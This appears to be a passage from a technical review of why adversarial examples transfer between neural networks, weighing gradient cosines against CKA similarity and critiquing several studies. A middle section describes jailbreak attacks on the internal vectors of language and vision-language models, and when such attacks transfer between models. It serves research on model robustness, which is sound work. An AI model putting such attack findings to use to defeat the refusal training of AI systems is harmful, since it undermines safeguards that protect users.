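Cosines this small make it hard to tell pairs apart. Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, repeat the first-order derivation for networks with many classes and test it on ensembles of three, five and seven networks trained on CIFAR-10. The cosine between the ensemble's gradients and those of the sources was 0.028, 0.029 and 0.020 respectively, and 66%, 67% and 73% of the attacks failed. They take this as support for the theory, since the largest ensemble had the lowest cosine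 and resisted best. But there are only three values, and from three to five networks the cosine and the resistance both rose slightly, whereas the theory predicts that resistance falls as the cosine rises. Each member of a larger ensemble also had less training data, so the differences in resistance may not be due to the gradients alone.

### Fifty fly-vision networks and six convolutional ones

Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, measured transfer rates and gradient cosines for the same 56 networks. Fifty belong to flyvis, a published model of the fruit fly's visual system whose connections follow a map of the fly's neurons. The other six are convolutional networks, two in each of three sizes, trained on the same task of estimating motion in film clips. For the attacks, Dhawan showed each network a moving striped pattern and counted an attack as successful if the estimated direction was wrong by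 more than 90 degrees.

Dhawan set the budget in two ways. In one, each source had the smallest budget at which PGD could fool it. In the other, all sources had the same budget, 0.32 times the contrast of the pattern.

| Source and target | Transfer rate, smallest budget for each source | Transfer rate, same budget for all | Average gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to fly | 14.8% | 61.2% | 0.137 |
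| Convolutional to convolutional, same size | 29.2% | 50.0% | −0.076 |
| Convolutional to convolutional, other size | 27.1% | 42.7% | 0.027 |
| Fly to convolutional | 10.9% | 44.5% | −0.005 |
| Convolutional to fly | 10.7% | 24.9% | −0.005 |

The fly networks look less alike than convolutional networks of the same size when each source has its own budget, but more alike when all sources share one budget. Dhawan offers no cause for the reversal and treats the rates as descriptive, but there is a possible explanation in the first-order formula. A network's threshold is the smallest budget at which a direct attack fools it. For the target, this is m/‖gₜ‖ in the formula, so an example transfers only if the cosine exceeds the target's threshold divided by the budget. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, in this linear approximation an attack whose budget equals the source's threshold can fool only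 targets with a lower threshold.

The typical fly network had a threshold of about 0.23 times the contrast. The common budget was about 40% larger, which lowers the required cosine from 1 to about 0.72. Strictly, because these were ℓ∞ attacks, the weighted agreement of signs replaces the cosine. The smallest attack that fooled one fly network probably often fell just short of fooling another. The small convolutional networks had thresholds near 0.13, so the common budget was about two and a half times their threshold, and for the larger ones it was 1.3 to 1.5 times. Their transfer rate nevertheless rose less than that of the fly networks, which would make sense if their gradients were less aligned.

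The convolutional results, however, come from only three pairs of networks, one pair in each of three sizes. Testing each pair in both directions under four conditions gives 24 outcomes, with 7 successes at the smallest budgets and 12 at the common one. The fly family has 2,450 ordered pairs per condition. Even if the 24 outcomes were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 12 successes would run from 31% to 69%, which includes the fly family's 61%. The interval around 7 successes would run from 15% to 49%, and its lower end is very close to the fly family's 15%. The rise within the fly family from 15% to 61% is well supported, but the convolutional ranking could easily change with a few more networks.

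Gradient cosines poorly explain the rates in the table. The fly family's average cosine is 0.137, far below the required 0.72, yet most of the fly attacks transferred at the common budget. Attacks from fly to convolutional networks transferred at 44.5%, and attacks in the other direction at 24.9%, although the cosine for a pair is the same both ways. Greater fragility in the convolutional networks would account for some of that gap, since the small networks have low thresholds.

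The task itself may also make transfer easier. Dhawan's measurements are consistent with attacks that work by adding motion in the opposite direction at places where the network is sensitive. Such a perturbation would tend to mislead any network that estimates motion. Its size alone does not explain its effect, because random noise of the same size reversed the estimated direction in none of 660 trials.

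### Changing a source on purpose

Correlations between gradients and transfer don't show whether changing one would change the other. In an early intervention study, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a trained source network for one pass through the training data so that its predicted probabilities moved closer to those of a second, independently trained network, the witness. They then attacked the altered source with PGD under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and tested the resulting adversarial examples on a range of target networks.

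The fine-tuning acted only on predictions, but much else changed with them.

| Measurement | ResNet-50, before | After | ViT-B/16, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence of predictions from the witness's | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Agreement rate with the witness | 80.7% | 82.4% | 78.9% | 85.0% |
| Gradient cosine with the witness | 0.043 | 0.096 | 0.026 | 0.063 |
| Gradient length at unaltered images | 0.056 | 0.032 | 0.060 | 0.029 |
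| Largest curvature of the loss at unaltered images | 4.16 | 1.25 | not measured | not measured |

The witnesses were a ResNet-18 and a small Transformer, ViT-T/16. After fine-tuning, attacks from the ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-18 targets 79.8% of the time, up from 44.5%. The rate also rose from 43.5% to 67.9% on VGG19, a convolutional network that wasn't used in the fine-tuning.

The cosine more than doubled, which fits the first-order account. But the source also became smoother, and this could improve transfer without making the source more similar to any other network. Shorter gradients should have no effect by themselves, because the source's gradient length cancels out of the formula. Lower curvature could help, because the best direction at the unaltered image then stays effective over more of the perturbation budget, and the attack is less likely to end on a narrow peak peculiar to the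 source. Ma and colleagues found flatter surroundings for the successful perturbations in the examples they plotted. They did not test a source smoothed to the same degree without a witness, which would have separated the two explanations.

Some of their other results suggest that smoothness matters a good deal. When they fine-tuned ViT-B/16 towards a ResNet-50 witness, its transfer rate to ResNet-50 targets rose from 19.7% to 32.6%, while its rate to the small Transformer ViT-T/16 rose from 36.4% to 79.9%. If the gain came mainly from greater likeness to the witness, it should have been largest for the ResNet-50 targets.

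The reverse pairing failed. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 towards ViT-B/16 lowered its transfer rate to all ten targets, including those with the ViT-B/16 design, where it fell from 18.9% to 17.7%. Ma and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are harder to align with Transformers than Transformers are with convolutional networks. They report no gradient cosines for this pairing, so fine-tuning may not have brought the gradients closer together, or it may have done so but made the ResNet-50 a worse source of attacks in some other way.

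## Mathematical cases in which transfer and representational similarity disagree

The only property of a network that affects an input attack is the function it computes, whereas CKA depends on the activations of one chosen layer. Two small examples prove that neither a high transfer rate nor a high CKA guarantees the other. Both examples are invented for illustration, and their networks are simple enough to check by hand.

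### Case A: the same function, low CKA

Suppose a hidden layer has 100 features that are uncorrelated across the inputs and each have a variance of 1. The next layer, the readout, turns these features into class scores. Suppose also that a copy of the network has one feature multiplied by 10 and the readout's weights on that feature divided by 10. The copy gives the same output as the original for every input, so it has the same input gradients, and any adversarial example that fools one network fools the other.

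To find the linear CKA between the two hidden layers, divide every sum in the formula by the number of inputs. Each feature of the original then has a dot product of 1 with its counterpart in the copy, except the stretched one, which has 10. The squares add up to 99 + 100 = 199. In the denominator, the original contributes √100 = 10. The copy has 99 features with variance 1 and one with variance 100, so it contributes √(99 + 10,000), or about 100.5:

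CKA = 199 / (10 × 100.5) ≈ 0.20

The same stretch lowers CKA only to 0.71 when the layer has two features. Stretching one of p equally variable features further lowers CKA towards 1/√p, which is 0.1 for 100 features and about 0.03 for 1,000. CKA falls because the stretched feature comes to determine nearly all the pairwise similarities in the copy, while in the original it is only one of many.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, tried a broader version of this by multiplying artificial representations by random invertible matrices. CKA fell to about 0 even when the matrices' entries had a small mean and a small spread. When the mean is not negligible compared with the spread, such a matrix stretches one direction far more than the others, much as in case A. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) reports a similar collapse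 in linear CKA under a relabelling that loses no information. Mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one variable from another, did not fall.

Training is unlikely to produce a stretch as extreme as this by itself. Suppose the feature is a single input of variance 1 multiplied by an incoming weight of 1, and its readout weight is also 1. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 before the stretch and 10² + 0.1² = 100.01 after it. Small random errors in the two weights also add about 50 times as much variance to the output after the stretch as before it.

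*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) analyses this freedom mathematically in two-layer linear networks. Braun and colleagues found that two networks can be similar in representation or in function without being similar in both. But networks that are robust to noise in their weights have much less freedom and must use task-specific representations. This may partly explain why CKA matched the layers of separately trained copies so well in the experiments by Kornblith and colleagues, even though the mathematics does not require it to.

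### Changing the CKA of a trained network

CKA can also fall when part of a representation moves and nothing is stretched. Davari and colleagues prove this for a centred representation in which a fraction ρ of the points stay where they are and all the others move the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, the linear CKA between the old and new versions approaches:

ρ / (1 − ρ) × ‖mean of the unmoved points‖² / (average squared length of all points) × √PR

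PR is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions share the representation's variance. It lies between 1 and the number of features. The direction of the move does not affect the limit, but the move has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are perpendicular to it.

Moving a single point away from the rest has the same effect on CKA as moving all the rest away from it, because shifting the whole cloud does not change CKA. With 10,000 images, the first factor is then about 0.0001. If the point started at a typical distance from the centre and the participation ratio is 25, CKA approaches 0.0005 as it moves farther away, although the other 9,999 images have not moved relative to one another.

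An experiment tested this on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, using its last layer before the output and 10,000 training images. It moved the representations of a group of images in a direction that kept the classes separable by the same boundaries. CKA soon fell to about 0, although a single linear classifier could still label both the original and the moved representations with over 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of one image also lowered CKA drastically, but only over a much longer distance.

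They then fine-tuned a trained network to keep its outputs close to the original ones while pushing the CKA between its layers towards chosen values.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Average accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.9% | 66.0% |
| CKA raised between first and last layers | 85.4% | 65.7% |
| CKA raised between all layers | 85.5% | 66.0% |
| CKA lowered between all layers | 85.4% | 65.5% |

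Fine-tuning could even make the grid of CKA values between layers resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot while reducing accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. In a Transformer, raising CKA reduced accuracy by at most 0.4 points, but lowering it between all blocks reduced accuracy by 3.5 points. In the convolutional network with CKA raised between all layers, fine-tuning had moved a subset of one class's images away from the others in the last hidden layer. This resembled the move in the theorem, although the training objective did not specify how to change CKA.

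These experiments did not include adversarial attacks, so they are not direct evidence about transfer. Two networks with nearly the same accuracy can make errors on different images, and even if they agree on every test image, they may respond differently to worst-case perturbations. The experiments show that CKA can change a lot while accuracy hardly changes, which is a weaker result than case A, where the functions are identical.

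Davari and colleagues also made the changes on purpose, and they accept that some of these transformations may never occur in many applications. But outliers do occur naturally. They cite earlier work that traced the high CKA between late layers of very large networks to a few dominant data points. They urge particular caution with networks whose training procedure is unknown or varies, such as publicly available pre-trained models.

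### Case B: high CKA, no transfer

In this case every input has three coordinates, s, u and v. The coordinate s is +1 or −1, equally often, and gives the correct class. The coordinates u and v are independent noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Network U computes the score s + 10u, network V computes s + 10v, and each predicts the class from the sign of its score. The noise term in each score, 10u or 10v, has a standard deviation of 0.1, so both networks are practically always right, because an error would require noise at least ten standard deviations from its mean.

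Let each network's representation be the single value it computes. Its variance is 1 + 10² × 0.01² = 1.01, and the covariance between the two values is 1, because they share only s. With one feature in each network, linear CKA is the squared correlation:

CKA = (1 / 1.01)² ≈ 0.98

The gradients of the two scores with respect to (s, u, v) are (1, 10, 0) and (1, 0, 10). Their dot product is 1 and each has length √101, so:

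cosine = 1 / 101 ≈ 0.01

Suppose an attack on network U takes a step of length 0.2 along U's gradient, in the direction that pushes the score towards the wrong sign. U's score changes by 0.2 × √101, or about 2.0, which turns a score of +1 into about −1. Network V's score changes by only 0.2 / √101, or about 0.02, so its prediction stays the same. A step of just over 0.1 is enough to flip U's prediction at a typical input, but V would need a step of about 10 in the same direction.

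On ordinary inputs, u accounts for only 1% of the variance in U's score. The attack moves u by about 0.2, or twenty standard deviations, which takes it outside the range of ordinary inputs. This step is short compared with the distance of 2 between the classes, but it changes U's answer because U gives u a weight of 10. CKA gives little weight to a direction along which the inputs hardly vary. An attacker needs a direction in which the network's score changes steeply, whether or not ordinary inputs vary along it.

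CKA can be even higher if each network keeps its two terms as separate hidden features that the readout adds together. The representations are then (s, 10u) and (s, 10v). The features 10u and 10v have nothing in common, yet CKA is 1 / (1 + 0.01²), or 0.9999. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves more generally that when one principal component changes, the effect on CKA depends on the square of that component's variance. Principal components are the uncorrelated directions of a representation, ranked by variance. Here the variance of 10u is 0.01, and CKA falls short of 1 by almost exactly the square of that variance, 0.0001.

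Trained networks have many low-variance directions where such differences could exist. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt deleted principal components from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with those of lowest variance. CKA detected no difference until 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%. Orthogonal Procrustes, an index that measures the distance left after rotating one representation to fit another as closely as possible, detected the change when about 85% of the components were gone and accuracy was 70%.

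*Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) describes a similar test on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. It counts a change as detectable when the change exceeds the difference between copies trained from different random weights. By this standard, CKA detected the removal of components only after 99% of them were gone. *Geometric Stability* (2026) tests random noise in the low-variance directions, those outside the directions that explain 90% of the variance. Small noise left CKA above 0.999, but larger noise lowered it.

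Networks that have learnt very different things can also have high CKA. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. The networks' early layers had relatively high CKA, although their filters looked very different and their features were not equally useful to a linear classifier.

None of these tests shows that case B is common. Attacks transferred about 69% of the time between the ResNet-50 copies that Hwang and colleagues trained from different random weights, so differences in low-variance directions don't block transfer between all trained networks. Anwar and colleagues, in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, found something closer to case B in Transformers that learn a linear relationship from examples in the input. Attacks transferred poorly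 between larger Transformers trained from different random seeds, even though these models performed similarly on ordinary inputs. But similar performance doesn't imply high CKA, so this result matches only part of case B.

### What stitching would report

In case A, a linear stitching map can undo the stretch, so stitching agrees with the transfer rate, while CKA differs from both.

In case B, the last step of network V only takes the sign of its score, so it still classifies practically every ordinary input correctly when it receives the value s + 10u from network U instead. Stitching agrees with CKA here, although no attack transfers. The stitching score is nearly perfect in both cases because it depends on accuracy on ordinary inputs. Testing the stitched network on adversarial examples made for V would reveal the difference, since they would fool V but not the stitched network.

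### Attacks on the representation itself

An attacker with access to the inside of a network can change its hidden activations directly. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, which appeared in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICLR, calls this a representation-space attack, and distinguishes it from a data-space attack, which changes the input. Its central claim is that data-space attacks transfer readily, while representation-space attacks transfer only when the networks' internal geometries match. An earlier version, from October 2025, gives the proof and the experiments in detail.

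The proof starts with a network that computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a vector of H hidden features and w is the vector of readout weights. Applying the same rotation or reflection Qᵀ to both vectors gives a second network with features Qᵀφ(x) and weights Qᵀw. This preserves their dot product, so the two networks compute exactly the same function, and every attack on the input affects them equally.

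An attack on the hidden features adds a vector δ to φ(x). Under an ℓ₂ budget of ε, the most damaging choice for the original network lies along w, and it changes the output by ε‖w‖. If the attacker adds the same vector to the rotated network's features, the effect is smaller:

effect on rotated network / effect on original = cos(w, Qᵀw)

This has the same form as the first-order result for input attacks, with readout weights in place of input gradients. If Q is a random rotation or reflection, the cosine has mean 0 and variance 1/H. The transferred attack pushes the output in the intended direction only half the time, and usually by very little. Several of the language models in the experiments have H = 4,096 features, which gives the cosine a standard deviation of about 0.016. The probability that its absolute value reaches t is at most 2·exp(−(H − 1)t²/2), which is less than three in a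 billion for this H and t = 0.1.

The two networks' representations differ only by a rotation, which does not affect CKA, so their CKA is exactly 1. Even when CKA and the transfer of input attacks are both perfect, attacks on the representation may not transfer, because these attacks require both networks to represent the same thing in the same coordinates. The average cosine similarity between the two networks' activations for the same input is a better check because rotation changes it.

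The researchers first tested the distinction on image classifiers, using attacks that applied a single perturbation to every image. Perturbing the pixels fooled other networks about as often as it fooled the source network, or slightly less often. Perturbing a hidden layer could be just as effective against the source but failed on other networks of the same architecture. The 2026 paper reports this failure for classifiers trained on ImageNet.

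They also attacked the internal vectors of eight language models, divided into three groups by vector size. The attacks were jailbreaks, which make a model comply with requests it has learnt to refuse. Success against the source model varied a lot from run to run, and the attacks overwhelmingly failed on the other models in its group. However, attacks transferred consistently between 13 versions of one Llama model, made by fine-tuning it on three datasets, often with the same success as on the source model.

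| Pairs of language models | Average cosine of activations | CKA | Transfer of attacks on internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one Llama model | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 | Consistent |
| Independently developed models | Below 0.05 | From about 0.4 to 0.99 | Rare |

The average cosine clearly separates related pairs from independent ones, but CKA doesn't, because some independent pairs score about as high as related pairs. We would expect this from the proof if the independent models were partly rotated versions of one another.

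The high CKA values may also be partly an artefact, because the researchers used only 100 prompts and the models have thousands of features per layer. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the standard form of CKA tends towards 1 as the number of features grows relative to the number of inputs, even for unrelated matrices. For two unrelated sets of p independent random features and n inputs, CKA is roughly p / (p + n), which gives 0.95 for 2,048 features and 100 inputs. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so the bias is probably smaller, but a CKA of 0.99 under these conditions is weak evidence of similarity.

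The main puzzle behind the work concerns vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2025) had reported that image jailbreaks transferred little or not at all to other models, even when the image was made using eight models at once. In the later experiments, text jailbreaks made on eight different pairs of vision-language models all transferred to others.

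The proposed explanation is that text enters through a discrete vocabulary, while images pass through a projector, which converts image features into vectors for the language model. Each model learns its own projector. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, no two models had similar vectors just after the projector, although CKA was high for some groups. Models built on the same language model had similar representations again by its last layer. Attacks made directly on the vectors after the projector did transfer. In the 2026 paper, aligning the representation spaces also restored transfer, both for image jailbreaks and for attacks on the internal vectors of language models. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of existing models, because the researchers changed the alignment themselves.

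The proof does not by itself explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer, because an image is an input. In the proof, a perturbed image would shift the features of the original and rotated networks in nearly perpendicular directions, as the 2026 paper reports for vision-language models. But the readout weights rotate with the features, so the two outputs would still change by the same amount, and perpendicular shifts alone would not prevent transfer. If an image jailbreak works on one vision-language model and fails on another, the two models must differ in function, since they respond differently to the same altered image. The October 2025 version acknowledges that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation, and that nobody has shown that its two similarity indices are sufficient to predict transfer.

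## Does CKA predict transfer between image classifiers? The correlational studies

The two constructed cases prove that CKA and the transfer rate can disagree. To find out how often they disagree among ordinary trained networks, researchers can measure both for many pairs and correlate them. Klause and Bunzel (2025) did this in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* for 20 convolutional image classifiers from torchvision, a public library of trained models. Hwang and colleagues had transfer rates for many more pairs, but no CKA values.

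### CKA for whole networks

CKA compares one layer with another, so a score for two whole networks has to combine many values. Klause and Bunzel computed CKA between every layer of one network and every layer of the other, then averaged the results. The scores had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of only 0.05. They ranged from 0.32, between a version of VGG11 and DenseNet-201, to 0.57, between SqueezeNet and MNASNet, two small networks designed for mobile devices.

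This average is an odd measure of similarity because most of the grid compares layers at different depths, so even a network compared with itself does not score 1. Suppose each layer has a CKA of 1 with itself and 0.4 with every other layer. A three-layer network then scores 0.60 against itself, and a 100-layer network scores 0.41. The score therefore depends on the number of layers and on how much the representation changes from layer to layer. Klause and Bunzel found that scores fell as the difference in layer count grew, and that DenseNets scored low against all other designs.

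They also proposed a second index, Diagonal Box Similarity, which compares only layers at roughly matching depths. It averages the values inside a box around each point on the grid's diagonal. With their preferred box size of 5, scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.75, and networks from the same family generally scored high. But the box size does not grow with network depth. If each box extends five layers in each direction, the boxes cover about 78% of the grid for two 20-layer networks and 7% for two 300-layer ones. The second index is therefore close to the first for small networks.

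### The correlations

Klause and Bunzel used nine attacks, five of them in both untargeted and targeted forms, for a total of 14 settings. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce one chosen wrong class. For each source network and setting, they correlated the other 19 networks' similarity to the source with the attack's success rates on them.

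The researchers found signs of a correlation when the source was AlexNet, a VGG network or a DenseNet, but none when it was a ResNet or a RegNet. No attack showed a consistent correlation across all sources. The second index gave similar results that fluctuated more. Some coefficients exceeded 0.8, but the researchers saw no clear pattern when they plotted the underlying data.

They reported absolute values, which hide whether more similar networks share more adversarial examples or fewer. Absolute values also make chance results look like weak relationships. With 19 targets and no true relationship, the absolute Pearson correlation averages about 0.19 and exceeds 0.46 about one time in 20. Across the 280 combinations of source and setting, about 14 would exceed 0.46 by chance.

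Differences in network size could also produce the pattern they found. The reported success rates tend to rise with the size of the target, while CKA falls as the gap in the number of layers widens. With a very small source, larger targets widen the gap, so CKA would fall as the success rate rose. With a very deep source, larger targets narrow the gap, so both would rise. With a medium-sized source, the two effects would partly cancel. This fits the results fairly well, since AlexNet is among the smallest networks and the DenseNets are among the deepest. However, ResNet-152 is also deep and showed no correlation. Comparing many sources against one fixed target would remove the problem.

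### Success rate or accuracy under attack?

Klause and Bunzel never define "success rate", and they don't give the dataset, perturbation budget or number of images. Several of their figures would make more sense if "success rate" meant the target's accuracy on the altered images, which is high when an attack fails.

| Transferred attack | Reported rate, untargeted | Reported rate, targeted |
|---|---|---|
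| PGD | 46% | 75% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 64% | 83% |
| Auto Conjugate Gradient | 89% | 89% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ₀ | 92% | 93% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ₂ | 93% | 93% |
| DeepFool | 92% | not tested |
| Spatial transformation | 94% | not tested |
| Square attack | not tested | 94% |
| Boundary attack | not tested | 94% |

A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one, so its success rate should be lower, but for PGD and the fast gradient sign method the reported targeted rate is much higher. The Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks look for the smallest change that fools the source model, so their examples tend to end just past its decision boundary. We would expect such examples to transfer poorly, yet their reported rates are about twice that of untargeted PGD. Both results make sense if the figures are accuracies instead of success rates. Untargeted PGD then does the most damage,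 with the target models classifying 46% of images correctly, and the attacks that make minimal changes have very little effect.

The differences between targets also suggest that the figures are accuracies. The average rate rises from 79.1% for ResNet-18 to 86.7% for ResNet-152, and from 80.2% for the smallest RegNet to 87.3% for the largest. SqueezeNet has the lowest average, 68.0%. We would expect the networks' ordinary accuracies to follow roughly the same order. Klause and Bunzel conclude that larger networks are more vulnerable to transferred attacks, but if the figures are accuracies, larger networks are more resistant.

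Neither reading fits all the reported figures. Direct attacks have an average rate of 87%, almost identical for targeted and untargeted versions. If that is a success rate, the transferred Carlini–Wagner attacks succeeded more often than the average direct attack, and if it is an accuracy, the direct attacks hardly worked. The text also gives a range of 75% to 92% for untargeted PGD across targets, but the average in the table is 46%, which is below that range.

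The same reported rate can be evidence for or against a link between CKA and transfer, depending on what it measures. SqueezeNet is most similar to MNASNet by CKA, but the rate for this pair is among the lowest reported. Klause and Bunzel cite the pair as an example of high similarity without high transfer. If the rate is an accuracy, however, the pair has unusually high transfer and would support the link. The rates cannot support a conclusion in either direction until someone establishes what they measure.

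### The decision tree

The paper's most positive result comes from a decision tree, which predicts a number by splitting the data at a series of thresholds. Its inputs were the similarity scores for a pair of networks and the number of layers in each. Klause and Bunzel fitted it to 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. They counted a prediction as accurate if it was within one percentage point of the reported rate.

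They describe the tree's accuracy as over 90% for Carlini–Wagner attacks and for black-box attacks, which use only a network's outputs. This is true only of the targeted versions, where accuracy was 91% and 96%, compared with 71% and 74% for the untargeted versions. When they combined all the attacks, accuracy fell to 8% for targeted attacks and 4% for untargeted ones, and the tree's squared error was larger than that of a model that always predicts the average.

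The tree's good results may not depend on CKA. The number of layers nearly identifies a network, and the rates for these attacks vary little from one source to another. Each target appears in 19 pairs, about 15 of which would be in the training data, so the tree could learn the usual rate for each target and predict it for the remaining pairs. If the figures are accuracies, this is even easier, because an attack that barely transfers leaves each target near its ordinary accuracy.

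The tree's inputs also did not include which attack produced each rate. Combining PGD with attacks whose rates are near 93% would therefore make its predictions inaccurate, whatever CKA contributed. Measuring what CKA adds would require refitting the tree without the similarity scores and testing it on networks absent from the training data. Klause and Bunzel report neither test. The second matters most for their intended use, in which the designer of a new network estimates its vulnerability from its similarity to existing ones.

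### Choosing source networks by CKA

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, November 2025) proposed using CKA to choose source networks for security tests, since an organisation cannot test its network against attacks from every possible source. Tramèr and colleagues had found that transferable adversarial examples can fill a continuous region with about 25 dimensions, and Cox and Bunzel consider it infeasible to map where such regions overlap for two networks. They suggest testing with at least one source that has high CKA with the target and at least one that has low CKA, then estimating the organisation's overall risk by regression.

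In their proposal, Cox and Bunzel assume that networks with high CKA share more adversarial examples and that networks with low CKA expose different weaknesses. They illustrate this with a conceptual diagram but run no attacks and compute no CKA values. They cite the earlier study by Klause and Bunzel as evidence that CKA helps to estimate the success of black-box attacks, but that study found no consistent correlation.

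They suggest thresholds of about 0.55 for high similarity and 0.35 for low similarity, based on the range in the earlier study, and advise adjusting them for each application. Both thresholds are two standard deviations from that study's mean of 0.45. If the scores were normally distributed, only about four of the 190 pairs would score above 0.55 and about four below 0.35, so most of the 20 networks would have no highly similar partner. The thresholds apply only to CKA averaged over all layers, because a score from only matching layers would usually be higher.

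If CKA is unrelated to transfer, the method is roughly equivalent to choosing sources at random. The attacks would still be useful tests, but the organisation would have no reason to believe they cover the target's weaknesses.

### Other direct evidence

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Revisit Similarity of Neural Network Representations From Graph Perspective*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) tested whether an adversarial example produces similar representations in the networks it fools. For each layer, they treat each input as a point in a graph and link it to the inputs with the most similar representations. Their index compares the links in two layers' graphs. CKA can be described in the same way, except that it links every input to every other.

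Chen and colleagues used a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 to make adversarial examples, then tested them on three other VGG networks with different random starting weights. On ordinary images, the networks' representations were relatively similar at all depths. On the adversarial images, the representations were less similar, although the attacks fooled the other networks too. Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples do not transfer by activating the same features.

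That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The attacks fooled the source network on only 41% to 56% of images, and the researchers processed images in batches of 100, so many of the images they compared were failed attacks. They give no transfer rates for individual pairs of networks, so we can't calculate how well the index correlates with transfer. The representations may also have become less similar because the images were unusual. Random noise of the same size would have been a useful control.

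By contrast, *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits had strongly correlated activations in a late layer, on both adversarial and ordinary images. The distance between the networks' weights did not correlate with the transfer rate. Because the activations were strongly correlated regardless of that distance, their correlation cannot explain much of the difference in transfer between pairs. The two studies used different datasets, networks and indices, any of which could explain the disagreement.

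Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, correlated a representational measure with transfer. They used five convolutional networks pre-trained on ImageNet and three other image collections of composite photographs, items of clothing and aerial views. For each pair, they fitted UMAP, which reduces data to a few dimensions, to the source's features, applied the same reduction to the target's features, and measured how closely the two sets of points overlapped. Attacks by the fast gradient sign method tended to be more successful when the overlap was greater, with a correlation of 0.56.

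A correlation of 0.56 accounts for about 31% of the variance, but the measure of overlap has weaknesses. It is the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point in one set to the nearest point in the other, so a single outlier can determine it. Unlike CKA, it also depends on the arbitrary order of the features, so reordering the target's features could change it without affecting any attack.

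Dale and colleagues measured the success of attacks by the target's accuracy afterwards, but one of the five networks, Inception-v3, performed much worse than the others before any attack. Some of the apparent transfer to it may therefore be errors it would have made without an attack.

Direct evidence on CKA and transfer between image classifiers comes mainly from Klause and Bunzel's ambiguous transfer rates; Dale and colleagues' result is for a different index. There appear to be no comparable studies of Procrustes distance or nearest-neighbour overlap for image classifiers, though a later section covers such correlations for language models. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (September 2026) found that transfer depended strongly on the pairing of source and target and suggested overlapping representations as one cause, but it measured neither representations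 nor gradients.

### Behavioural predictors

Studies of behavioural measures have produced clearer correlations. Severi, Pearce and Oprea (2022), in *Bad Citrus*, compared 13 networks trained on CIFAR-10 using a distance called Zest. To compute it, they masked or altered many combinations of patches in 128 reference images and fitted a linear model to each network's responses to the variants of each image. Two networks are close if their linear models have similar weights for the same patches. This is similar to comparing input gradients, but coarser, and it requires only the networks' outputs.

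They correlated Zest distance with the transfer rate separately for each target, with the other 12 networks as sources. Fixing the target, which Klause and Bunzel's study did not do, prevents differences in how easily targets are fooled from creating a correlation. With PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the correlation was −0.87 for a DenseNet-161 target and averaged −0.59 across targets, meaning that closer networks shared more adversarial examples. The correlation was only −0.11 for MobileNet and about zero for VGG-11, which adversarial examples from the other networks rarely fooled. With 12 sources, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and each transfer rate came from only 100 images. The strong results for the DenseNets are therefore more reliable than the average.

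*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that input gradient similarity and the smoothness of the source model also correlate strongly with transfer. *BlackboxBench* (2023) describes architectural similarity as an unreliable predictor and instead compares the perturbations that two networks produce for the same images. This comparison predicts transfer better but comes close to measuring transfer itself. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of attacks on real computer-vision services, found no straightforward way to define the similarity that is supposed to make attacks transfer.

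No study here tests a behavioural measure and CKA on the same networks and attacks, so the stronger correlations don't show which kind of measure predicts transfer better. But behavioural measures, such as the transfer rate, would be unaffected by the stretched hidden layer in case A.

### Do representational indices predict behaviour at all?

Two benchmarks test whether representational indices follow other aspects of behaviour. Neither includes adversarial attacks, so they bear on transfer only indirectly.

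*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* collects a set of representations and takes the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference. For each index, it then computes the rank correlation, across the other representations, between distance from the reference and difference in accuracy. A good index should give larger distances where the accuracies differ more.

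Each test used either the accuracy of a probe (a simple classifier trained on the representation) or the accuracy of the whole network on unusual inputs. The indices included CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA, a weighted version of CCA.

| What varies | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random seed, BERT | Probe for sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
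| Deleted components and random seed, BERT | Probe for sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
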